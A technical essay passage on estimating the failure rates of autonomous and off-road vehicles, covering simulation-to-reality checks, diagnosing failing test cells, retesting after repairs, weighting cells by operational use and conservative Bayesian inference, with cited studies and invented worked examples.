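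The new cell must consist of operating conditions that the tester can set before a run. OpenPilot's failures are an obvious starting point because they formed four clusters, each combining direct sunlight or rain with a low or high speed relative to other vehicles. The truck's failures are harder to convert because a series of perception errors is not an operating condition. Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer and 5 metres further away, and all 100 runs at each distance ended in a collision, but adaptive stress testing still selected the errors in those runs. To measure the failure rate of a cell defined by cut-in distance, a tester would have to draw the errors from their ordinary distribution.

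Ordinary sampling may then find nothing, as it did in the first 2,000 runs. If the new cell's failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Importance sampling within the cell is better in that case, as long as the tester records the probability of every set of errors drawn.

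## Checking a failing cell against reality, finding the cause and testing the repair

Fresh runs can confirm that a cell fails in simulation, but the simulator itself may be causing the failures. Suppose the company makes 1,000 fresh runs in the bad cell (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h) and 50 of them fail. The vehicle may really have trouble seeing there, or a rendering fault may make the glare much stronger than a real camera would record. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call simulated failures that do not recur in reality false alarms. The opposite error is false confidence, where failures that would happen in reality do not appear in simulation. If the simulated wheels raise no dust, for example, dry gravel at 40 km/h may look safe when a real vehicle would lose sight of the road.

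Engineers investigate flagged cells, so they will probably discover a false alarm, but they have no reason to investigate a cell that passed. Zhao and colleagues note that false alarms may be tolerable while missed hazards are catastrophic. The company should therefore run some of its real trials in cells without simulated failures, starting with those where the simulator leaves something out, such as dust, ruts or mud.

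### Agreement overall and in each cell

A simulator can reproduce the overall failure rate exactly and still place the failures in the wrong cells. Suppose the low-sun failures on gravel come from a rendering fault, and the real rate in that cell is 0.1%. Suppose the simulator also omits dust, which hides a real failure rate of 5% in another cell that also makes up 0.5% of use. The overall rate is then 0.1245% both in simulation and in reality, so comparing overall rates would not reveal the error, however many tests were run. The company would try to repair a low-sun fault that the vehicle doesn't have, and release it with the dust fault unrepaired.

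Researchers seldom use more than one kind of measure to check whether simulated and real tests agree. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% of them reported some kind of measurement or validation. Only 61 studies covered more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic images do not guarantee that the vehicle will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as in reality.

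*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) proposes reporting how the gap between simulation and reality varies across scenarios instead of giving one average. It tests the idea on simulated survey answers, not vehicles, and its bounds are loose when each scenario has few samples. A vehicle tester would also have to look at the extreme end of the curve, because a gap that 95 of 100 cells stay within doesn't limit how large the gap can be in the other five.

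### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity, which compares the failure rates estimated from simulated and real tests. If *p̂*ₛ is the estimate from simulation and *p̂*ᵣ the estimate from real tests, the simulator meets the standard when

P(|*p̂*ₛ − *p̂*ᵣ| < *ε*) > 1 − *α*

where *ε* is the largest acceptable gap and *α* is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The gap has three parts:

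*p̂*ₛ − *p̂*ᵣ = (*p̂*ₛ − *p*ₛ) + (*p*ₛ − *p*ᵣ) + (*p*ᵣ − *p̂*ᵣ)

Here *p*ₛ and *p*ᵣ are the true rates in simulation and in reality. The outer terms are sampling errors, which shrink as the tester adds simulated or real tests. The middle term is the simulator's bias, which remains until somebody improves the simulator.

In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The tester wants the simulated rate to be within 2 percentage points of the real one with 95% probability.

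| Simulated test | Near misses | Gap from the road rate | Probability of a gap within 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 1.15 points | 83% |
| Twice as many runs | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 0.85 points | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | 0.5 points | just over 95% |

Zhao and colleagues get the 83% by treating the gap as normally distributed around the observed 1.15 points, with a standard deviation of √(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) = 0.88 points.

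The 500 road scenarios contribute 86% of that variance, so extra simulated runs reduce it only slightly. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only from 83% to 84%. Most of the rise to 91% occurred because the simulated rate happened to move closer to the road rate.

The improved simulator is also checked against the same 17 near misses as the old one. Adjusting a simulator repeatedly until it matches one small sample may fit it to chance features of that sample, so the final check should use new road scenarios. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator with the same error as the real sample can pass on this measure, and they recommend checking again as real driving data accumulate.

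They then make 50,000 runs in the approved simulator and get a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the rate in simulation. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with real rates from about 2% to 5.4%, and that uncertainty remains even though the simulator passed the check.

### Twenty real trials in one cell

The same check is almost useless in a single cell with few real trials. Suppose the company has 2,000 simulated runs and 20 real trials in a cell, and the true failure rate is 1% in both simulation and reality.

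If the real failure rate is 1%, all 20 real trials will pass with probability 0.99²⁰ = 82%. The observed real rate is then zero, and so is its estimated variance. The simulated rate of about 1% is within 2 percentage points of zero, so the simulator passes the check. But a simulator in which the vehicle never failed would also pass, and 20 passes are compatible with a real failure rate of up to 14%.

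In the remaining 18% of cases, at least one real trial fails, and the observed real rate is 5% or more. The simulator fails the check even though it is perfect. A perfect simulator therefore has the same 82% chance of approval as one that shows no failures.

An exact test would handle the zero count correctly, but there would still be too little data. If the simulated rate is 1%, the company needs at least two failures in 20 real trials to show, at the 5% level, that the real rate is higher. If the real rate is 5%, the chance of seeing that many is only 26%. Measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 real trials.

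A high simulated failure rate is easier to refute than a low one. If the bad cell really failed 5% of the time, the chance of 59 real trials all passing would be less than 5%. But if the simulator is right, those trials would include about three rollovers on average.

A safer and more informative approach is to compare something every trial produces, such as the distance at which the vehicle detects a rock. If the average is 12 metres in simulated low sun and 25 metres in real low sun, with a typical spread of 5 metres, 20 real trials are plenty to show that the simulated glare is too strong. The vehicle can make these measurements at walking pace or with a person driving.

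The system may also make the same decision in simulation and in reality for different reasons. Tong and Zhao (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, propose a measure called decisive feature fidelity, which uses matched pairs of real and synthetic images to check whether the system relies on the same features in both. For example, a vehicle might brake for a rock in the real image but for an oddly drawn shadow in the synthetic one, a difference that comparing only the braking would miss.

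Replacing simulated parts with real ones can show where a mismatch arises. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared full simulation, a physical vehicle in virtual surroundings, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests. It used a small-scale vehicle with a camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the bad cell's failures disappeared when a real camera replaced the simulated one, the company would suspect the rendering.

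### The Mississippi State study

A simulator can match a vehicle's usual behaviour and still miss its failures, as a Mississippi State University study from about 2022 shows. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Carruth, Goodin and colleagues tested an off-road vehicle that had to drive down a straight lane and around an obstacle. The study had three phases.

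| Phase | Conditions and software | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Rain, dust and sensor errors, with three ways of detecting obstacles | 3,000 simulated |
| Path planning | Six speeds, nine obstacle widths, firm and soft ground, with three planners | 32,400 simulated |
| Real vehicle | Gravel and soft soil at 5 to 11 metres per second | 254 real, with simulations for comparison |

In the perception phase, the vehicle drove at 10 metres per second towards a concrete barrier. Rain ranged up to 28 mm per hour, and dust in front of the barrier ranged from none to an opaque cloud. The vehicle failed in 6.5% of all trials but in fewer than 1% of those with ideal conditions. Rain degraded stereo cameras much more than lidar.

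The true state of the world is available in the simulator, so Carruth and colleagues could measure the error at each stage of the software. They compared the sensor's point cloud with the one in clear air, the estimated position with the true position, the obstacle map with the correct map, and the path with the ideal path. Map errors were only weakly related to point cloud errors but clearly related to position errors. However, none of the errors within the software strongly predicted whether the vehicle would fail. A large perception error in a failed run is therefore only a clue to the cause.

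In the path-planning phase, two of the three planners were more likely to crash at low speeds. The obstacle stood in the exact centre of the lane, so passing on the left or right looked equally good, and these planners sometimes delayed choosing a side until it was too late. The third planner had a penalty for changing sides and usually chose earlier. Soft ground had no effect on the failure rate.

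For the last phase, the team planned 400 real trials. They completed all 200 on gravel but only 54 on soft soil, because the test field dried out. On gravel, the simulator predicted average speeds very well, and the simulated paths had the same general shape as the real ones. But the real vehicle failed 12 times there, while the simulated one never failed. Carruth and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the positioning system, which sometimes calculated the wrong heading at start-up. The simulator did not include this fault.

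They conclude that the simulated and real failure rates matched within 90% confidence intervals, although their results show a difference at 11 metres per second. With 50 trials at each speed, the individual comparisons are weak. Across all four speeds, however, there were 12 failures against none, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 times if the rates were equal.

On soft soil, neither the real nor the simulated vehicle failed, but the simulated one drove too fast. The simulator left out ruts 3 to 6 inches deep and up to 45 kg of mud on the vehicle. The team could not reproduce the rain and dust tests with the real vehicle, so those failure rates remain unchecked.

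Newer off-road work has the same difficulty at higher speeds. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners in 9,900 simulated runs at 5 to 10 metres per second, on terrain reconstructed from drone photographs, and in 48 real runs at the same site, on one route at 4 to 5.5 metres per second. In the real runs, the older planner failed once, when it left the path and a person had to take over. The new planner passed all 24 of its runs, which still leaves an upper bound of about 12% on its failure rate. For safety, the real tests excluded the highest speeds and the hardest routes, so they could not check the simulated rollovers under those conditions. The simulator also gave the planners perfect position data, which would hide the kind of heading fault that Carruth and colleagues found.

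### Changing one condition at a time

Once the company has reason to believe the failures are real, it can look for their cause by repeating the failed runs with one thing changed. Everything else stays the same, including the map, the starting position and the random seed. Suppose the 50 failed runs in the bad cell give these invented results:

| Change | Runs that still fail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50 |
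| Sun raised to 45 degrees | 1 |
| Speed reduced to 15 km/h | 3 |
| Tyre grip of sand, appearance of gravel | 47 |
| Appearance of sand, tyre grip of gravel | 2 |
| True obstacle positions in place of the camera's | 0 |

The vehicle evidently fails to see obstacles against bright gravel, and grip has little to do with the failures. The company could not learn this by replacing gravel with sand, because that changes both grip and appearance. In the last row, correcting the perception removes the failures, which is stronger evidence of the cause than a large perception error would be.

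The unchanged repeat is necessary because, if the simulator gave different results each time, most of the 50 runs would pass on a second attempt whatever the tester changed. Using the same seed may not prevent this. For example, if the simulator draws a random number for each dust particle, adding dust can shift every later draw and change the traffic. Using separate random sequences for traffic, terrain and sensor noise solves this problem.

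The tester should also repeat the 950 runs that passed, since a change may cause new failures. Matching the runs makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail at 25 km/h and 40 fail at 22 km/h. In two independent sets of runs, a difference of ten could easily be chance. But if the runs match and 38 fail at both speeds, 12 fail only at the higher speed and 2 only at the lower one. If speed made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

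Testers should start from failed runs. The weakness in the example appears only when gravel, low sun and moderate speed occur together, so a tester who starts on sand at noon and changes one condition at a time will never find it.

Baxter and colleagues compared their planners from matched starting conditions. The new planner rolled over less often, but it also received a more detailed terrain map. They repeated the test with the same smoothed terrain for both planners. The new planner still rolled over less often, so the more detailed map could not be the only reason.

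Runs that pass can also help with diagnosis. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, a 2026 study of an off-road convoy, Hickey and Vlahopoulos feed false data to the following vehicle and score each run against one without false data. The score distinguishes an ordinary success from a mission the vehicle barely completes. Their search found failures with position errors that started at only 1.1 metres and grew by 0.1 metres per second.

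### Repairing the fault or restricting the ODD

The company can repair the fault or remove the cell from the ODD. In the example, removal excludes only 0.5% of use and lowers the overall failure rate from 0.1245% to 0.1%. Removal works only if the vehicle can detect when it is about to enter the excluded conditions and has something safe to do instead.

The vehicle can avoid the bad cell fairly easily. It can calculate the sun's elevation from its clock and position, look up gravel on a map and choose its speed. It could drive at 15 km/h on gravel when the sun is low, if new runs confirm that this is safe.

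Dust is harder because the vehicle has to recognise it with its sensors. Suppose a dusty cell has a 5% failure rate, and the vehicle recognises the dust and stops safely in 90% of runs. If the runs where it misses the dust are no more dangerous than the rest, the failure rate falls to 0.5%. But dust that hides an obstacle may also keep the software from recognising the dust. If the vehicle recognises the dust in only half of the runs that would end in failure, the rate falls only to 2.5%.

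NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD suggests that this problem is real, since the system often failed to detect poor visibility. Tesla has updated the detection software, but according to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, recognition, the alert to the driver and the system switching off. Even at 25 km/h, a vehicle travels about 7 metres during each second of delay.

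False detections also cause unnecessary stops. If the dusty cell accounts for 0.5% of runs and the vehicle wrongly detects dust in 2% of the others, about four in five of its stops for dust will be unnecessary.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe a more gradual approach for a self-parking car. The car measures conditions such as fog, light and speed, and a Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities depend on one another) estimates how reliable its object detection is at that moment. They also use decision trees to refine the ODD's limits from simulated runs. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, but another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light and fog if the rain is not too heavy. There is no obvious reason why driving faster would be safer, so a tester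 should check such limits with fresh runs before relying on them.

Restriction makes most sense for rare conditions that the vehicle can reliably recognise, and it can protect users while engineers work on a repair. The company still has to test the excluded cell, with runs in which the vehicle starts outside it and drives in, to see whether the vehicle slows down or stops in time.

### Retesting every cell after a repair

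The company can first test a repair by repeating the 50 failed runs. If many still fail, the repair has not worked. Even if all pass, the engineers may have fitted the repair to those particular runs, so the company also needs new runs in the cell.

Other cells need retesting because a repair can change the vehicle's behaviour everywhere. If engineers make the obstacle detector more sensitive, for instance, the vehicle may start braking for shadows on steep slopes. Suppose the repair lowers the bad cell's failure rate from 5% to 0.1% but raises the rate in the other cells from 0.1% to 0.125%. The overall rate is then

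0.005 × 0.1% + 0.995 × 0.125% = 0.1249%

which is slightly worse than before. Few testers would notice the damage from failure counts alone. In the 19,800 runs outside the bad cell, the company should expect about 25 failures instead of 20, a difference well within chance.

The company can use matched seeds here too, repeating all 20,000 runs with the new software and looking at every run that passed before and now fails. At one minute per run, this takes one computer two weeks. Five new failures with no old ones disappearing would be much clearer evidence than a rise from 20 to 25 failures in independent tests. Engineers call these new failures regressions. In its letter, NHTSA notes that Tesla often uses the term in its internal documents, and asks how Tesla defines it.

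*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends assessing a change's impact and planning the new tests before making the change. It also warns that vehicles with different software versions may be in use at the same time. Testers should therefore record the version with every run and every field failure, or they may combine results from what are really different systems.

### The value of old passes

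Results from before a repair describe the old software. The tester can discard the old passes or give them some weight.

Littlewood and Wright found in 1997 that, after a repair, keeping the whole test record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero, which discards the failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) discusses this result. In one example, a tester wants about 99% confidence that the next 46 runs will all pass, and starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. If the tester keeps the whole record, this takes 4,602 runs without a failure, or 9,229 runs in total if one fails. Restarting after the failure would take at most 9,204 runs in total, which happens when the failure comes on the last of the first 4,602.

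The number of runs required depends heavily on the prior. Salako and Muhammad also use the least favourable of the priors that match the original prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rates. With that prior, the tester needs 46,861 runs if none fail, or 52,320 if one does.

A repair can make the system less safe, so assuming that it changed nothing is still not the worst case. That assumption also counts old passes in full, even in cells where the vehicle may now behave differently.

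Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old passes count as evidence when conditions change. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer passes, adding the 1,000 winter passes raises confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 0.1% from 84% to 90%. More winter driving would add little, because it would not remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

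This example assumes that the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so the company cannot apply the figure of 120 after a repair. In simulation it can avoid this problem by repeating every run, but real trials are too expensive to repeat in full. The company should first repeat real trials in the repaired cell and in any cells where the matched runs show that the vehicle now behaves differently.

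## Combining the cells into an overall failure rate

Customers and regulators usually want one failure rate as well as a map of weak spots. The company split 20,000 runs equally among the cells and recorded 33 failures, a rate of 0.165%, but the true rate in use is 0.1245%. The measured rate is higher partly by chance and partly because the bad cell (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h) had twice the share of test runs that it has of actual use.

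Adding more runs, still split equally among the cells, would remove only the random error. The share of failed runs would approach (99 × 0.1% + 5%)/100 = 0.149%, a fifth above the true rate.

### Weighting the cells

Every run in actual use falls in exactly one cell. The overall failure rate is therefore the sum, over all cells, of the probability of being in a cell multiplied by the probability of failing there:

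*p* = Σ *w*ₕ*p*ₕ

To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester replaces each *p*ₕ with the observed rate, *k*ₕ failures in *n*ₕ runs. The bad cell contributes 0.5% × 5% = 0.025%. The other cells each have a weight of 1.005%, and their 23 failures together contribute 1.005% × 23/200 = 0.116%. The weighted estimate is the sum, 0.141%.

Weighting the failures, as in importance sampling, gives the same result. Each failure counts as 0.5 in the bad cell and 1.005 elsewhere, so the 33 failures count as 28.1, and 28.1/20,000 is 0.141%. Wiesbrock proposes this correction for old test results that weren't sampled from the operational profile. The correction only works if every cell that occurs in use has some runs. If two cells with a weight of 1% each had no runs, the overall rate could be up to 2 percentage points higher than the estimate from the tested cells, a difference many times larger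 than the estimate.

The variance of the estimate, which Neyman allocation minimises, is the sum of *w*ₕ² · *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ over all cells. With the observed rates, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.025 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.141% is within one standard error of the truth.

The formula adds the cells' variances because it assumes that their errors are independent. But shared maps could make the estimates in all cells too high or too low together. In the worst case, the cells' standard errors would add, and the overall standard error would be about 0.11 percentage points, more than four times what the formula gives.

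### Why adding up the bounds fails

A cautious tester might replace each observed rate with its 95% upper bound before computing the weighted sum. The 80 cells without failures have a bound of 1.5% each and make up 80% of use, so they contribute 1.2%. With the other 20 cells, the total is about 1.7%, fourteen times the true rate. By comparison, 20,000 runs drawn from the operational profile with 25 failures would give an upper bound of about 0.17%.

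The sum is so high because it assumes the company was very lucky in every cell at once. If all 80 cells really failed 1.5% of the time, their 16,000 runs should have produced about 240 failures. The chance of seeing none would have been 0.05⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁴.

Pooling only those 80 cells would be wrong in the opposite direction, because the company picked them for having no failures. Zero failures in 16,000 runs would give a bound of 0.019%, but the true rate in these cells is 0.1%.

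A better method is to combine the variances. The weighted estimate plus 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of about 0.18%, and allowing for the skewed distribution of small counts raises it to about 0.19%. This works here because the failures are spread over 20 cells of similar weight. It would not work if one cell made up half of all use and had no failures in its 200 runs. That cell would add nothing to the estimate or its variance, even if its true failure rate were 1%, which would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

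If no run fails anywhere, there is a simple bound that takes account of the weights. The chance of a test with no failures is about e to the power −Σ *n*ₕ*p*ₕ, so at 95% confidence Σ *n*ₕ*p*ₕ is at most 3. The highest overall rate that fits has all the risk in the cell with the most use per run:

upper bound = 3 × the largest value of *w*ₕ/*n*ₕ

For the equal split, the bound is 3 × 1.005%/200 = 0.015%, practically the same as for 20,000 runs drawn from the profile. If one cell made up 10% of use and still had only 200 runs, the bound would be 0.15%.

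When some runs have failed and the cells' weights are very unequal, the tester can use Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws a plausible rate for every cell from its posterior distribution, computes the weighted sum, and repeats this several thousand times. The 95th percentile of the sums is the upper bound. The choice of prior matters, because adding one imaginary failure to every cell would again outweigh the real failures. The earlier prior based on the other cells, with a weight of 400 runs, gives an average overall rate of 0.157%.

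### Where the weights come from

The best source for the cells' weights is a log of actual use, but even a good log may contain too few runs in rare cells to estimate their weights precisely. If 5 of 1,000 logged runs fall in the bad cell, its weight could be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.2%. The overall failure rate could then range from 0.11% to 0.16%, even if every cell's failure rate were known exactly.

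Before the vehicle is in use, there may be only separate statistics for each condition, which don't show how often the conditions occur together. Suppose that 20% of driving is on gravel, 8% is under a low sun and 31% is at 20 to 30 km/h. If the three are independent, the bad cell's weight is 20% × 8% × 31% = 0.5%. But all the low-sun driving at a quarry might be on gravel, which would make the weight 2.5% if speed were still independent. If all that driving were also at 20 to 30 km/h, the weight would be 8% and the overall failure rate almost 0.5%.

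Wiesbrock builds weights for a railway ODD from statistics on each condition and the dependencies between conditions. The modeller first gives each condition its own (marginal) distribution. For example, each season has a probability of 25%, wind speed follows a standard curve from meteorology, and 10% of lines are urban. The modeller then states how the conditions depend on one another. Some dependencies are logical, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as high-speed lines having longer, straighter pieces of track.

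An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps all the marginal distributions and fits the stated dependencies as closely as possible. An invented example shows the effect. If it snows 10% of the time and is cold 25% of the time, independence would put three quarters of the snow in warm weather. The rule against warm snow leaves only one solution:

| | Snow | No snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
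| Cold | 10% | 15% |
| Warm | 0% | 75% |

To describe a tendency, such as temperature rising towards midday, the modeller draws a curve *F*(*t*) of the typical temperature at time *t*. Among the joint distributions with the given marginals, the algorithm chooses the one with the smallest average distance between the temperature and the curve. This is an optimal transport problem. A noise setting controls how closely temperature follows the curve, from as closely as the marginals allow to complete independence from the time of day.

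The results go into a Bayesian network, and the tester can sample whole test cases from it. One case might have an urban line with five pieces of track, two road crossings and fog.

This approach needs far fewer numbers than a table of every combination, and an expert can read and criticise the assumptions. But the marginals do not determine the joint distribution, so the weight of a rare combination depends largely on the curve and noise setting the modeller chooses. Wiesbrock's railway model is a demonstration and omits some obvious dependencies, such as cars slowing down near a crossing. He suggests checking the stated dependencies against data. Directly counting the share of use would be better for the few cells with high failure rates.

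### When the use changes

Suppose a customer uses the vehicle mainly for early work on gravel, and the bad cell's weight rises from 0.5% to 5%. The other cells shrink in proportion. The true overall rate becomes

0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.345%

which is 2.8 times the old one, although the vehicle has not changed. The bad cell now causes 72% of all failures instead of 20%.

The company can recalculate its estimate without new runs because it kept the results for each cell, not just the total of 33 failures in 20,000 runs. With the new weights, the estimate is 0.36%. Its standard error triples to 0.080 percentage points because the result now depends mostly on the 200 runs in one cell. Replacing those 200 runs with 1,000 new ones would halve the standard error.

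Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, give a similar example for a web service with five classes of requests. The least reliable class has a weight of 10% and the most reliable has 40%. Swapping these two weights raises the expected failure rate from 0.26% to 0.52%. With equal weights for all five classes, it is 0.36%.

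Older studies seem to disagree about how much a wrong profile matters. The software engineer John Musa found that the error in the estimate was almost always less than a fifth of the error in the profile, while another case study found that the two errors grew in proportion. Both findings can be right. If each weight is wrong by Δ*w*ₕ, the overall rate is wrong by Σ Δ*w*ₕ*p*ₕ. This error grows in proportion to the errors in the weights, but because those sum to zero, it disappears if all cells have the same failure rate. In the company's case, every percentage point of use that moves into the bad cell adds 0.049 percentage points to the overall rate.

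Reweighting assumes that a change in use alters how often each cell occurs but not the mix of conditions within it, an assumption Pietrantuono and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption could easily fail at the quarry. If the 5% failure rate comes from driving straight into the sun, and the new haul road runs due east, the cell's failure rate will rise as well.

### Cells for image classifiers

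Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried to extend the weighted sum to neural networks that classify images. They estimated the probability that a classifier mislabels its next input. Their main example uses points in a unit square, each with one of two labels.

1. They made the cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest two data points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they used cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
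2. They estimated the cell weights by kernel density estimation, which replaces every data point with a smooth hill and adds up the hills. A cell's weight is the height at its centre multiplied by its area.
3. They classified random points from each cell and counted the share of wrong labels. Any cell whose data points had different labels counted as failing every time.
4. They multiplied the rates by the weights and added them up.

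Both the weight and the rate of a cell are uncertain, so the variance of their product has three terms:

E[*p*ₕ]² · V[*w*ₕ] + E[*w*ₕ]² · V[*p*ₕ] + V[*w*ₕ] · V[*p*ₕ]

where E is the expected value and V the variance.

The estimated failure rate was 0.489%, but the unweighted average over the cells was 0.298%, because most mistakes occurred near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs were also common. An unweighted average can therefore be too low as well as too high.

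The upper bound at 97.5% confidence was 0.490%, which is suspiciously close to the estimate. On the test data, the classifier was wrong 1.8% of the time. If those points came from the same profile, as the method assumes, the estimate and the 1.8% measure the same error rate. Chance in the test data may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that, for a cell without data, the method takes the classifier's most frequent answer as correct, so it treats a classifier that is mostly wrong there as mostly right. The variance formula also treats the weights as independent, but the hills were about 50 times as wide as a cell, so neighbouring weights are too high or too low together.

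In high dimensions, the method has too many cells to test. With 250 divisions per dimension, three dimensions already have 15.6 million cells, and a small image has hundreds of dimensions. For two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the cells with the highest weights.

| | Digits | Photographs |
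| --- | --- | --- |
| Cells tested | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Computing time, from the time per cell | 20 hours | 43 hours |
| Estimated failure rate | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Error rate on test data | 2.4% | 8.5% |

They give no variance for these estimates. For the untested cells, they suggest assuming an average failure rate or the worst case. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, assuming the worst case adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate, which is far too much for a system that fails once in 800 runs.

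*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to make it more practical for large problems. It adds safety-argument templates and case studies with simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. A tester doesn't need any of this for a vehicle with 100 cells defined by terrain, sun and speed, because the simulator provides the correct outcome and the tester can run tests in every cell.

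### Conservative Bayesian inference

Some assessors skip the cells and work directly with the overall rate. One method for this, conservative Bayesian inference, is designed for cases where failures are very rare and the assessor cannot justify a complete prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor supplies only a confidence *θ*, before the test, that the failure rate is at most some target *ε*, and the lowest rate that is physically possible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.

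They prove that the worst prior has just two possible failure rates. If the claim is that the rate is at most *L*, and the test has no failures, the two rates are *ε* and one just above *L*. This is the hardest case because good systems are then as bad as the assessor's statement allows, while bad ones only just break the limit, so a series of passes does least to tell them apart. After *n* passes, the confidence in the claim is

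*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

Suppose the company is 90% confident before testing that its overall rate is at most 0.01%, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1%. The company needs about 830 runs without a failure, compared with 2,995 without a prior.

The paper's main example shows the same saving on a larger scale. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Without a prior, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles, and with 10% prior confidence, 476 million. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence *θ*, which the assessor has to justify from design reviews, simulations and experience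 with similar systems. No number of passes can support a claim stricter than *ε*, because the worst prior puts all the good systems exactly at *ε*.

The most pessimistic prior also depends on the quantity being calculated. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to minimise confidence in a limit on the failure rate can give an optimistic estimate of the expected failure rate.

One approach treats a change of use as one more uncertain belief. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous, supporting the same safety claim there takes another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it takes 170 million. This single confidence figure doesn't account for what the assessor may know about how the two cities differ, such as that one gets twice as much rain.

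### Popov's model of changing road conditions

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to any method that treats all miles alike. His model gives each road condition its own accident rate, with a beta prior. The conditions' weights in the overall rate follow a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several shares that sum to 1. Both the rates and the weights are easy to update. The accidents and miles in a condition update its rate, and the miles in all conditions update the weights.

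In his invented example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident. The prior on the weights counts as only 100 miles, so the new miles largely replace it.

| Condition | Weight before | Weight after | Expected accidents per mile before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
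| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| Overall | | | 0.229% | 0.245% |

The expected failure rate falls in every condition but rises overall, because the cars spent more time than expected in the most dangerous one. Confidence that the overall rate is at most 0.2% falls from 41% to 36%, whereas it rises to 56% in a model that pools all the miles.

Popov also finds conservative Bayesian inference too optimistic, with a confidence of 54% for the same limit and 93% for a limit of 0.3%. But he gets these figures by entering the prior confidence in limits of 0.2% and 0.3% as confidence in a target of 0.1%. With matching limits, the method would leave the confidence at its prior values, 41% and 82%. These are still higher than the 36% and 76% from his own model, so his main point still holds. But if two of the 500 miles have accidents, conservative Bayesian inference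 becomes extremely pessimistic. The confidence in a limit of 0.1% drops to about one in a million, because under the worst prior a good car would now have an accident only once in 100,000 miles.

The surprising rise in the overall rate depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future use. If a test manager sent the cars into difficult conditions, the weights should stay as they were, and the expected overall rate falls from 0.229% to 0.195%. In simulation the tester always chooses how many runs each cell gets, so that number is not evidence of how often the condition occurs in use. Updating the weights from the equal split would pull the company's estimate back towards the misleading 0.165%.

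The two models also make opposite assumptions about whether miles driven in one condition are evidence about another. Pooling, as Popov points out, counts a mile in one condition as a mile in every other, while his model gives it no value outside its own condition. Since the same software drives in all conditions, a mile in one probably provides some evidence about the others, but less than a mile driven in them.

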